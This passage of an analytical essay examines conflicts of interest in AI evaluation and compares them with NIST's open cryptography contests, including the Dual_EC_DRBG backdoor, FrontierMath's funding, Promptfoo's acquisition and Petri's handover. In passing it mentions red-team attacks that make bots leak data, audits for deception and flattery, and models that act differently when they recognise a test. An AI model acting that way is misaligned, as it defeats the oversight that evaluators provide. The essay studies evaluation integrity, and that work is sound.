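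The main concern is that experts who write training data for one model and later judge several may prefer the model that has learned to answer as they do, even if no one is dishonest. Keeping the questions secret stops other companies from training on the test, but it doesn't remove this bias.

Bansal and Maini illustrated the problem with two AI models in place of the experts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each responded to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of responses. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies on 805 new questions. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own responses 50.7% of the time, and Claude preferred the one trained on its own 60.9% of the time.

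The result shows that the choice of judge matters, but two judges aren't enough to tell which is biased. GPT-4o was the only biased judge if the Claude-trained copy deserved to win 61% of the time, but nearly all the bias was Claude's if the copies were equally good. Human experts may also be less consistent in their preferences than a single AI model. Bansal and Maini say they don't see the effect in the actual SEAL rankings, so their experiment is a reason to check such leaderboards, not evidence that Scale AI has favoured its clients.

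One suggestion is that evaluators publish a statement of their financial ties and keep evaluation separate from their other business, as banks must do with some of their divisions. Using different experts for evaluation and for the other business would address the bias more directly than disclosure would.

### Which biases open data would reveal

Publishing the data behind a benchmark lets rivals look for these biases themselves, but some kinds of data are much more useful than others.

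| Possible bias | Data that would reveal it | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing only the best version | Every version tested, with its votes and rating | Tests that a company runs in-house |
| Unequal access to questions | How often each model appeared and who received the questions | How companies used the questions in training |
| A judge favouring its family | All the answers and verdicts, so that other judges can repeat the work | A preference that every available judge shares |
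| Questions that suit one family | The questions, their authors and every model's answers | Questions that the builder rejected or never wrote |
| A data seller favouring its clients | The client list and which experts did both jobs | Informal advice to a client about what the test rewards |

Judge favouritism is the easiest bias to check, because anyone with the answers can have another model mark them again. Selective publication is almost impossible to see unless the record is complete. Arena had released a great deal of data, but Singh and colleagues still had to collect contests from the live website to find the private versions.

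If a builder leaves out a subject its model handles badly, rivals can't find the gap from open data alone. They have to compare the benchmark with a definition of the skill that the parties agreed on beforehand, or with other builders' tests of the same skill. Published scores also wouldn't have revealed that OpenAI had access to most of FrontierMath's problems.

To stop companies from training on live questions, a builder could publish the verdicts and the record of tested versions immediately but withhold the questions until it retires them. Alternatively, it could let rivals examine the questions in a secure test environment. Waiting until the questions are retired is a reasonable compromise for a benchmark that lasts six months. But if questions stay in use for three years, buyers and regulators will have acted on the scores long before anyone can check whether the questions were fair.

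## Open competitions in cryptography

Outsiders can check an AI leaderboard only against the data its operator publishes. Cryptographers, who design methods for keeping data secret, have tried a more open process. Since 1997, the US standards agency NIST has run three large contests in which companies and academics publish competing designs in full and then try to break one another's. At least one company that lost the first contest now builds the winning design into its products. People who ran or took part in the contests wrote most of the record, but it is unusually detailed, and outsiders can check much of it.

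### A secret cipher that few people wanted

A cipher scrambles data so that only someone with the key, a secret number, can read it. In the 1990s the US standard cipher was DES, whose 56-bit key had about 72 quadrillion possible values. By 1998 a purpose-built machine could find the right key by trial and error in 56 hours.

The government had already tried to introduce something stronger. In 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which contained a classified cipher called SKIPJACK and a way for agents with a court order to recover the key. Because outsiders couldn't examine SKIPJACK, the government asked five experts to study it, and they found no significant risk of a shortcut attack. Smid (2021), who was responsible for NIST's next attempt, writes in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* that few people changed their minds about the process. Manufacturers doubted that foreign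 customers would buy the chip, and in 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a flaw in the key-recovery system. By 2001 the government had virtually abandoned the chip.

SKIPJACK looked strong for its key length when the government published it in 1998, so the five experts had apparently been right. But their approval hadn't persuaded people who couldn't repeat the work. An AI panel that asks rivals to trust a benchmark because a few experts have seen the hidden questions could fail to persuade them for the same reason.

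### How NIST chose the Advanced Encryption Standard

In January 1997 NIST published draft requirements for a new cipher and asked for comments. At a workshop that April, participants helped settle the key sizes, which critics of DES had argued about for twenty years. Few academics came, so NIST held its later meetings alongside conferences cryptographers already attended.

The formal call followed in September. Each entry needed a full specification, working code and an analysis of known attacks. NIST wanted a cipher that anyone in the world could use without paying royalties. Submitters had to list every patent they knew their design might infringe and supply written agreements to waive royalties if it won (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001, *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*). NIST also warned that it might use antitrust law against anyone who hid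 a patent and later tried to enforce it.

NIST received 21 packages, 15 of them complete. They came from twelve countries, and companies including IBM, RSA Laboratories, Deutsche Telekom and the Japanese telephone company NTT submitted eight of them. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, did not enter. NIST had worried that if the NSA entered and won, foreigners would think the contest was a sham.

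At the first conference, in August 1998, audience members proposed attacks while the designers were still presenting. By the second, in March 1999, researchers had claimed attacks on five of the 15 candidates. One was Deutsche Telekom's MAGENTA, whose attackers included designers of two rival entries, Twofish and Serpent. They stood to gain from its failure, but anyone could check their mathematics.

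Delegates at the second conference filled in a sheet saying which candidates should go forward. Their five favourites were the five finalists that NIST announced that August, although NIST treated the sheet as unofficial. Delegates gave their views again at the last conference, in April 2000. The table's 1999 figures come from Smid, and its 2000 figures come from a mailing-list post, *AES cryptosystem contenders... a look back*.

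| Finalist | Submitted by | Yes/no in 1999 | For/against in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rijndael | Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, Belgium | 77 / 1 | 86 / 10 |
| Serpent | Academics from Britain, Israel and Norway | 52 / 7 | 59 / 7 |
| Twofish | Bruce Schneier and colleagues, United States | 64 / 3 | 31 / 21 |
| RC6 | RSA Laboratories | 79 / 6 | 23 / 37 |
| MARS | IBM | 58 / 6 | 13 / 84 |

The 1999 sheet was about which candidates should reach the final and the 2000 poll was about the final choice, so support was bound to narrow. But the order also changed, and the two finalists submitted in a company's name, MARS and RC6, ended up last. Nobody had broken either one, and Bellovin (2000), in *nothing major at AES-3*, reported that all five finalists still looked solid and that he had learned more from the papers on speed than from those on attacks. In one study of smart cards, adding a defence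 against attackers who measure a card's power use made both MARS and RC6 run nearly eight times slower. With the defence in place, Rijndael was almost three times as fast as its nearest competitor.

NIST also got useful information from the designers by asking each of them, in front of the audience, which finalist they would favour apart from their own. Rijmen named RC6. The other four named Rijndael, provided it repeated its scrambling step at least 18 times instead of the planned 10 to 14. A panel choosing AI evaluation tools could put the same question to companies that own candidate tools. A company might name a weak rival to protect its own entry, but it would have to do so in front of people who could tell the rival was weak.

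In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, without the extra repetitions. NIST rated Rijndael's margin of safety as adequate in its report and those of MARS, Serpent and Twofish as high, but Rijndael performed well on almost every kind of device. NIST's team had considered scoring the finalists by formula but decided against it, because people disagreed about the weights and introducing a formula late, without public discussion, would look unfair.

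Everyone could submit entries, attack them and comment, but NIST, which had no entry of its own, made the final choice. In a fully open multi-party selection, the parties would have shared that decision. Leaving it to NIST kept owners from voting on their own tools, but it required everyone to accept NIST as the judge.

### How far users trusted the result

NIST couldn't force private companies or foreign governments to use AES, so whether they adopted it is a fair test of whether they trusted it. IBM, whose own cipher lost, built instructions for AES into its mainframe computers. Ronald Rivest, who co-designed RC6, called Rijndael's adoption "a major milestone in the history of cryptography". The NSA approved AES for classified information in 2003. By the time Smid wrote, NIST's testing programme had validated more than 5,770 AES products, compared with fewer than 700 DES products over thirty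 years. These are stronger signs of acceptance than an AI company citing a benchmark on which it does well.

These cases don't prove that the open contest produced the trust. SKIPJACK's critics objected to the government's access to keys as well as to the secrecy, so its failure can't show what effect secrecy alone would have had. DES suggests that wide use isn't proof of trust. IBM designed it, the NSA advised on it in secret and critics suspected a hidden weakness, yet banks all over the world used it. Companies that exchange data need a common cipher and may accept one they don't much like.

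NIST later sponsored a study of AES's economic impact, which estimated the benefits at between 29 and nearly 2,000 times the cost. The estimate depends on how far one extrapolates from 169 survey responses, and the figures mostly reflect the value of having a strong cipher, regardless of how NIST chose it.

### SHA-3 and a late change to the winner

NIST repeated the method in November 2007 to choose a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. In practice, nobody should be able to find two files with the same fingerprint, or to work back from a fingerprint to a file that produces it. NIST received 64 entries and accepted 51. Outsiders soon began to break them, and the designers of ten conceded defeat before the second round. NIST cut the field to 14 and then to five, and in October 2012 it chose Keccak, which Daemen had helped to design.

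In August 2013, after the contest had ended, NIST presented a plan to change a Keccak setting called the capacity, *c*. The best general attacks on Keccak take up to about 2 to the power *c*/2 steps. Keccak's designers had entered the 256-bit version with a capacity of 512, and NIST planned to reduce it to 256. This would have made the function faster but cut the work of finding a file to match a given fingerprint from 2²⁵⁶ steps to 2¹²⁸. No one can perform 2¹²⁸ steps either, and Keccak's designers supported the plan. Many cryptographers still objected because NIST was about to standardise a different version from the one they had spent five years attacking.

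A few weeks later, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST dropped the change that autumn and published the standard with the original capacities in August 2015. The change was probably sound, but people trusted only the exact design they had tested. Rivals who had accepted a shared AI test might react the same way if its builder changed the weights after winning.

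### Dual_EC_DRBG, the standard that had no contest

The leaked documents drew attention to Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that NIST had adopted as a standard in 2006. Computers use random-number generators to create encryption keys, so someone who can predict a generator's output can work out the keys and read the messages.

The generator keeps a secret number *t* and uses two public points, *P* and *Q*, on a mathematical curve. Anyone can multiply a point by a number, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the result to the number. The generator takes its output from *tQ* and its next secret number from *tP*. If someone picked the points so that *P* = *dQ* and kept *d*, they could compute

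$$d\,(tQ)=t\,(dQ)=tP$$

They would then know the next secret number and could predict all later outputs. The generator discards 16 bits of each output, so they would first have to try about 65,000 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time.

The NSA supplied the standard's *P* and *Q* without showing how it had picked them. At a 2007 conference, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever picked them could know *d*. NIST left the generator in the standard for nearly eight more years. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA kept *d*, so the backdoor remains a well-founded suspicion. In 2015 Juniper Networks found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers discovered that someone had replaced Juniper's *Q* with another point, apparently to read customers' traffic.

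RSA, whose laboratory had entered the AES contest, made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in a product it sold to software developers. In December 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under the contract that set this default. RSA denied knowingly weakening its product.

The generator had gone through a standards committee and a period of public comment, and critics had identified flaws in it before the 2007 talk. But it never competed against alternatives, and no one won a prize or a place in the final by breaking it. The generator was far slower than the others in the same standard, so a comparison like the one that hurt MARS would probably have eliminated it.

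In September 2013, NIST advised people to stop using the generator. It left the generator out of a draft revision of the standard in 2014 and published the final revision in June 2015. A panel of outside advisers, including Rivest, told NIST in 2014 to hire more cryptographers and depend less on the NSA. NIST then wrote down its principles for developing cryptographic standards, which include openness, balance and transparency.

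Cryptographers already had a partial remedy for suspicious constants, which was to derive them from a public recipe that left the designer no choice. The builder of an AI benchmark could do something similar by publishing a sealed record of 5,000 candidate questions, then using a public lottery to pick the 500 that count. This would prevent the builder from dropping questions on which its own model did badly, though it could still write 5,000 that suited the model.

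### The post-quantum contest

If anyone builds large quantum computers, they will break the methods that most computers now use to agree on keys and sign documents. In December 2016 NIST invited proposals for replacements. It accepted 69 entries, and NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* (2017) lists six conferences about them between 2018 and 2025. NIST chose four designs in July 2022. It published the first three standards in August 2024, according to NCCoE's *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

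| Contest | Complete entries | Finalists | Time from call to standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 15 | 5 | about 4 years |
| SHA-3 | 51 | 5 | nearly 8 years |
| Post-quantum | 69 | 7, plus 8 alternates | nearly 8 years |

Some designs failed late in the competition. Rainbow, a digital signature method, had reached the final when Ward Beullens showed in February 2022 that a laptop could recover a secret key over a weekend. Beullens worked at IBM, whose researchers had helped design both other signature finalists. That July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, which NIST had just kept for further study, in about an hour on a single processor core. Microsoft's researchers had helped design SIKE, and the company had offered $50,000 to anyone who broke a small version of it.

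In a 2023 paper, Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who had entered several designs, tried to measure how well the process separated good entries from bad ones. He counted an entry as a failure if the smallest version its designers proposed was easier to break than the rules allowed. By then 48% of the 69 entries had failed, including 25% of the 48 that nobody had broken in the first round and 36% of the 28 that NIST advanced to the second. NIST's selection therefore seems to have done no better than keeping every unbroken entry would have. But attackers concentrate on designs that are still in the running, so they were more likely to find flaws in the entries NIST kept. The numbers are also small, with ten failures among the 28 entries and twelve among the 48, and the two groups overlap.

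The French research agency CNRS and the cryptographer Jintai Ding held patents that might have covered Kyber, the algorithm NIST chose for agreeing on encryption keys. When NIST announced its choice in July 2022, it said it might switch to another finalist, NTRU, if it hadn't signed licence agreements by the end of the year. It had signed them by November. NIST had more bargaining power because it had a good alternative and had said it might use it.

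Bernstein also accused NIST of hiding its dealings with the NSA, and in 2022 he sued to obtain its records. In 2023 he argued that NIST had overstated the security of the smallest version of Kyber by multiplying two figures that it should have added. NIST disagreed, saying that the science left room for different views. Bernstein had a professional stake, because one of his designs had competed with Kyber. Others could check his public argument about the calculation, but his suspicions about the NSA were harder to settle because the evidence was in NIST's files.

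### A test of trust in late 2026

AI models have since become much better at finding weaknesses in ciphers. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a candidate in a follow-up contest for signatures, and a new attack on versions of AES with fewer repetitions than the standard uses. The model took about 60 hours to produce the HAWK result. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack cut the estimated work needed to break a medium-sized version from 2¹⁵⁰ basic operations to 2¹⁰⁸, a factor of about four trillion, but remained impractical. HAWK's designers, who had known of the result since June, withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the public announcement. HAWK had already passed two rounds of expert review, as qtonicquantum points out.

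The contest worked as intended, since HAWK failed before it became a standard. But surviving years of human attack is now weaker evidence that a design is safe.

On 30 November Anthropic published results that bear on standards already in use. Kyber, now called ML-KEM, and the signature standard ML-DSA depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Both standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure to save time and space. Anthropic's model found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. Over a decade, Bernstein and others had warned that such structure might help attackers. *S-unit attacks* (2021), on NIST's public forum, discusses one line of attack.

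An outside panel of cryptographers had received the results on 16 November and published its assessment on the same day as the papers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time of the attack as roughly

$$n^{\,\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n}$$

where *n* is the size of each structured block and *k* is the number of blocks. This grows much more slowly with *n* than cryptographers had expected. But the standards keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by raising *k*, so the improvement doesn't help an attacker much. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest version of either standard, and older attacks, themselves hopelessly impractical, would cost far less.

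CIRG expected the attack to improve. It recommended that organisations keep adopting the standards, use the strongest versions they can, combine methods that depend on different mathematics and be ready to replace any one of them. It also urged NIST to standardise more varied designs. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a guide from the security firm Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) also concluded that the results don't break lattice-based cryptography. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. CIRG's opinion is better evidence than NIST's because NIST was defending its own choice.

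The standards have passed this test so far, but trust in them is qualified and only a few days old. CIRG's advice to continue also depends on the weakness of the older methods, which a much smaller quantum computer could break. An organisation might follow that advice despite serious doubts about ML-KEM, just as an AI company might keep using a flawed benchmark because it has no better one.

Other discoveries that week were harder to judge. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of findings that affect some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and the NSA told operators of classified systems to move faster to post-quantum methods. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised by the urgency because the new algorithms are all relatively young.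 In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) criticised the government for refusing to say which methods the findings affect. OpenAI and Anthropic then issued their own assurance that the public faced no immediate threat (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

NIST had foreseen a problem of this kind in 1997, when it asked what to do if the NSA reported a classified weakness in an AES candidate. It found no good answer and went ahead, hoping it wouldn't happen. Anyone with the training can read the lattice papers and disagree with CIRG, but users have to take the word of the companies and agencies that hold the unpublished findings. NIST's statement of confidence covers only the results Anthropic had reported.

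### Why an AI test is harder to judge than a cipher

A break in a cipher is easy to recognise. Castryck and Decru could recover a secret key, and SIKE's own designers could confirm that it was the right one. There is no equally clear sign that an evaluation tool measures the wrong thing. A rival can demonstrate some faults, such as a wrong answer key or a trick that earns points without skill. But if a deception test rates a model as honest, there is no known answer to check that rating against.

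When reviewers find no serious flaw in a tool, that is stronger evidence of its soundness if they were likely to catch one. Suppose half of all candidate tools have a serious flaw. If reviewers catch such flaws 90% of the time, a tool that passes review has a 9% chance of being flawed. If they catch them 20% of the time, the chance is 44%. Hundreds of cryptographers have strong professional reasons to break a famous cipher, but few people make a career of discrediting benchmarks.

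Ciphers and AI tests also differ in what must stay secret. A good cipher stays safe even when everyone knows how it works, because only the key has to be secret. NIST could therefore publish every candidate in full. Many AI tests depend on secret questions, so a contest between them would have to hide the questions, which most need checking. The parties would again have to trust a few experts, as with SKIPJACK.

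The stakes also differ, because an AI evaluation can rank the companies that use it and a cipher doesn't. IBM lost some prestige when NIST chose Rijndael over IBM's cipher, MARS, but Rijndael protected IBM's customers as well as anyone else's and cost nothing to license. In Farrell and Simcoe's committee model, the loser gives in sooner when it gets nearly as much as the winner, and the royalty-free rule brought the AES contest close to that situation. An AI company whose model does badly on the chosen test may lose sales every time someone publishes the scores.

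Even the quickest contest took about four years, which was acceptable for a cipher that people expected to use for thirty. Most benchmarks would be obsolete before such a contest ended. NIST's approach would suit an evaluation harness better, because a harness lasts longer, its code can be public, and rivals can measure its speed and try to cheat it. The questions that run on the harness would need to be replaced more often and checked in a different way.

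## AI tools whose funding or ownership came into question

In the AES contest, NIST made entrants declare their patents and agree to waive royalties before it chose a winner. AI developers tend to deal with commercial interests later, if at all. They adopt a tool because it works well, and only learn who paid for it, or see it change owners, once they depend on it. Since late 2024, questions about funding or ownership have come up over a mathematics benchmark, a harness, an auditing tool and an interpretability platform, all of which OpenAI or Anthropic had a stake in.

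### FrontierMath

The research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of math problems hard enough to challenge the best AI models. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. To keep the problems out of training data, they signed non-disclosure agreements and avoided emailing about them or typing them into shared online editors.

OpenAI had most of the problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns its core 300 problems. Epoch AI had approached several possible funders first, so the benchmark might have been much smaller without OpenAI's money. Under the contract, Epoch AI can test any company's models and publish the scores. It needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers, so a rival can't inspect the answers used to score its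 model unless OpenAI agrees.

Epoch AI staff said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Outsiders can't check this, and OpenAI could benefit without breaking the agreement. Its researchers could run each experimental model on the problems and keep the changes that raised the score, while a rival would have to wait for Epoch AI to test its models.

The public learned about the arrangement in stages. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the funder, and asked for it before the November announcement. OpenAI gave permission only shortly before 20 December, when it announced its o3 model and said that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. Epoch AI then added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. In January 2025, after critics raised the matter online, Epoch AI explained who owned the problems and who had access to them.

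The contract only partly explains why Epoch AI didn't tell contributors more about the funding. Epoch AI says it was always free to tell them that an AI company was paying. It told some of them, but not systematically, and it didn't name the company.

Some critics objected that mathematicians who thought they were helping the public track AI progress had helped one company make its models more capable. Others accepted the funding and even the access but objected to the concealment. Epoch AI staff apologised and said they should have refused any deal that left contributors uninformed.

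The main technical remedy was a held-out set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't see. A staff member first described it as already in place, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician said the group was still developing it, and the formal statement also describes it as unfinished. So nobody outside OpenAI had verified the 25% score when the company announced it. The set is also small. If a model can solve a quarter of all the problems, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points between its scores on the 50 held-out problems and the other 250.

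Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they take part, and to publish the same information. It has since tested OpenAI's models itself, and in April 2025 it reported that the released version of o3 solved about 10% of the problems, far below OpenAI's figure. OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model with more computing power and on a smaller set of problems, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI misused its access.

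A later result on a harder set of 48 problems is more informative. Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of them and that Epoch had held out the other 20. In January 2026 it reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 (50%). If OpenAI's access had inflated the score, the model should have done better on the 28, though the held-out problems may have been easier. The split can't restore the trust of a mathematician who would have refused to work for OpenAI, but it did let readers look for an unfair advantage.

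### Promptfoo

Promptfoo is an open-source tool that companies use to test their own AI products. A developer writes a file listing the prompts, the models to try and the rules for grading the answers, and the software runs the tests. It can also attack a product automatically, for example by trying to make a customer-service bot leak private data. According to Webster and D'Angelo's *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, more than 350,000 developers had used the tool by March 2026, and 130,000 were using it each month. The company had 23 employees.

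On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo and would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI "coworkers". Promptfoo's users can compare OpenAI's models with those of its competitors, so OpenAI would own a tool that helps customers decide whether to buy from OpenAI.

OpenAI and Promptfoo announced their deal on the same day, so everyone learned of the new stake at once, unlike with FrontierMath. The praise in the two announcements came from OpenAI, Promptfoo's founders and two Promptfoo investors, who all had an interest in the deal. One of those investors, Andreessen Horowitz, also backed the company behind Chatbot Arena.

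The only remedy was a written promise from Webster and D'Angelo that Promptfoo would stay open source and continue to support a range of models and providers. They set no minimum period and named no outside body to judge whether OpenAI had kept the promise. Open code gives users some protection, since they can copy the last version they trust and develop it separately. But volunteers would struggle to replace 23 paid staff, especially when new models appear every few weeks.

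In June, OpenAI (2026) said it was winding down Evals, its testing product, and recommended Promptfoo instead. It planned to make Evals read-only for existing users on 31 October and shut it down on 30 November. Gonzales (2026) warned in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* that some companies might not notice if their tests stopped running, because their software could still approve a new release.

The change made customers less dependent on OpenAI in one respect. Evals kept tests and results on OpenAI's platform, whereas Promptfoo users keep their tests in their own file and can run them on their own computers. But OpenAI was sending customers to a tool it had agreed to buy. Its migration guide presents Promptfoo as open-source software and doesn't mention the acquisition, which a customer choosing a harness would want to know about.

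Customers who move have to recreate their tests by hand. OpenAI warns that some scores may differ and advises customers to validate any automated judge they rebuild. Since they have to do this work anyway, it is a good time to compare Promptfoo with harnesses that no model company owns.

The user numbers predate the takeover, so they don't measure its effect on trust. Growth after June would be hard to interpret too, because OpenAI has been directing its own customers to Promptfoo. How quickly the tool supports new models would be a better sign. Suppose it used to add OpenAI's new models after two days and rivals' after three, but now adds OpenAI's after one day and rivals' after twelve. Rivals' new models would be missing from many comparisons just after launch, when customers are most curious about them. An unchanged gap would be good evidence that OpenAI was keeping its promise. Anyone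 could measure the gap, because the public record of code changes shows when Promptfoo added support for each model.

### Petri and its new steward

Two months after OpenAI announced the Promptfoo deal, Anthropic gave away Petri, one of its own tools, which tests AI models for behaviour such as deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests. An auditor model invents a situation and talks to the model being tested, and a judge model then scores the conversation. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reported that Anthropic had tried the tool on 14 leading models by Petri's launch in October 2025.

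Anthropic's stake was obvious from the start because it had put its name on Petri and sells Claude, one of the models the tool compares. It has also used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its staff could learn which behaviours lower a model's Petri score and try to correct them before release. Rivals could do the same with the public code, but they started later and didn't choose what it measures.

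*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 8 May that Anthropic had transferred Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation. Anthropic said the move would keep Petri independent of any AI company, so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral. No scandal preceded the transfer, but Anthropic apparently expected some people to doubt a test run by one of the companies it scores.

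Meridian Labs is now Petri's neutral steward, though how neutral it can be depends on what it received from Anthropic.

| What could pass to a steward | Why it matters | What Anthropic announced |
|---|---|---|
| The code | The steward can fix faults without permission | Already open source; Meridian Labs takes over development |
| Decisions | The old owner can't block a change that hurts its scores | No rules for approving changes or settling disputes |
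| Funding | The steward can afford to annoy the old owner | No mention of money |
| Staff | The people who understand the tool no longer work for a tested company | No mention of staff |

If Anthropic paid for Petri's maintenance and its engineers wrote most of the new code, the transfer to Meridian Labs would change little except the name on the website. But without any help from the original engineers, Meridian Labs might maintain the tool badly. It could resolve most of the doubt by publishing a list of its donors and a record of who proposes and approves each change.

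Even a complete transfer of Petri couldn't undo the choices Anthropic made in building it. The Decoder's description of the first tests listed whistleblowing, alongside deception, among the problematic behaviours Petri found. Some people might want an AI model to report a company that poisons a river, while others would say a model shouldn't contact the authorities on its own judgement. Anthropic had to take a position on this to build the tool, and a rival whose models behave differently might call the result a policy disagreement rather than a safety failure.

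Petri 3.0, which Anthropic announced with the handover, reduces some of these concerns and adds others. It separates the auditor from the model under test so that users can adjust each independently, which should make it easier to try auditors from different companies. But it also connects Petri to Bloom, another Anthropic tool, for deeper tests of particular behaviours, so Meridian Labs has inherited more of Anthropic's ideas about what to look for.

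An add-on called Dish makes the tests more realistic by using the instructions and surrounding software that a model has in real use, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. But an outsider may have those materials for one company's model and not for another's. The second model would then face a less realistic test, and might look safer because it could more easily recognise that it was being tested.

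Meridian Labs could check whether the scenarios it inherited from Anthropic favor Claude by asking people with no ties to Anthropic to write new ones. If Claude misbehaved in 4% of the old scenarios and 9% of the new ones, while a rival misbehaved in 10% of both, Claude's lead would shrink from six percentage points to one. This would mean that Anthropic had either chosen scenarios that suited Claude or fixed the particular faults it knew how to find. In both cases, users would have reason to rely less on the old scores.

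Use of Petri outside Anthropic is so far weak evidence of the handover's effect, because it began before then. Anthropic had already used Petri in a collaboration with OpenAI by the time the tool launched, and the UK AI Security Institute had made it a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research before the handover. Stronger evidence would be a release report in which OpenAI or Google published Petri results that made its own model look worse than Claude.

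### When neutral stewardship is likely to work

Anthropic compares the transfer with its donation of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. MCP is a standard for connecting AI models to other software. OpenAI had adopted MCP months before Anthropic donated it in December 2025, and the two companies helped found the fund that now holds it. The case shows that rivals can share a tool under a neutral steward, but not that neutral stewardship led them to adopt it. MCP also doesn't rank companies or their models, so companies had less reason to distrust its builder.

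Giving a tool away is also much easier for some builders than for others. Anthropic earns its money from Claude, so it lost little by giving up Petri. Promptfoo's tool was its business, and its investors expected a return. If the start-up had promised to transfer the tool to a nonprofit after a takeover by a model company, it would have been less attractive to the buyers most likely to pay a high price. Such a promise is probably realistic only if the builder makes it early, perhaps in return for having its tool chosen as the shared one, or if it covers only the open-source part.

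Transferring a benchmark to a steward works least well when an AI developer has already seen the answers. OpenAI could give the FrontierMath problems to a nonprofit, but the nonprofit would have to commission new ones because OpenAI has seen the solutions.

Relying on one steward for several tools can also expose them all to the same risks. Meridian Labs' collection includes Scout, Petri and Inspect, which government institutes use widely. If one AI company became Meridian's main donor, several important tools would acquire the same conflict of interest. They could also all fall behind if Meridian ran out of money.

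### Goodfire

Goodfire builds tools for examining and changing what happens inside AI models. Its platform, originally called Ember, gives users "direct, programmable access" to a model's internal activity, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. The company also uses interpretability to train models and sells that work to customers.

Goodfire's tie to Anthropic dates from its seed funding, which included money from a fund that Menlo Ventures leads jointly with Anthropic, according to Menlo's *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think*. Anthropic then took part in Goodfire's $50 million round of April 2025, which was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* doesn't name Anthropic among the investors in the $150 million round of February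 2026, but Anthropic may still hold its earlier shares.

The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down.

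The price would have been at least four times Goodfire's February valuation of $1.25 billion. An employee's 0.5% stake would have risen in value from about $6 million to at least $25 million. The temptation to sell remains after declining one offer, since OpenAI or another developer could make a better one.

On 16 November, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four embedded assessors, alongside Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's researchers will use the company's own platform to monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

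Whether that matters depends on how OpenAI uses the results. A company can hire any consultant to improve its models, and it will suffer much of the harm if the advice is bad. But OpenAI also presents Goodfire's work as part of an independent assessment of its safety. If it cites the findings to regulators or the public, Goodfire's interests matter. Anthropic's stake could make Goodfire harsher on OpenAI, the prospect of a sale could make it more lenient, and Goodfire's own product gives it a reason to emphasise the kinds of problem the product can fix.

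The public knew about Anthropic's investment long before the assessment, but learned of the takeover talks from the press. Most of the early criticism concerned issues other than ownership. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers complained about the programme's narrow scope, limited contact with employees and lack of access to internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Bak-Coleman did raise Goodfire's ownership, as an example of AEF-1's gap concerning competitors.

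The cool-off periods in OpenAI's protocols could deal with an employee who moves between the companies, but not with Anthropic's shares in Goodfire or a possible sale. OpenAI's disclosure rules could at most reveal those interests. OpenAI evidently trusts Goodfire's skill and discretion enough to let it examine OpenAI's models despite Anthropic's backing, but outsiders who want to know whether those models are safe need a different kind of assurance.

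### Why interpretability results are harder to check

A rival that doubts a benchmark score can usually buy access to the model and rerun the test, if it has the questions and settings. To repeat an interpretability result, it would need the model's internal activity. Companies such as OpenAI keep this secret for their best models, partly because it could help competitors copy them. Competitors are therefore the least likely to get access, although they have the strongest motive to find a mistake.

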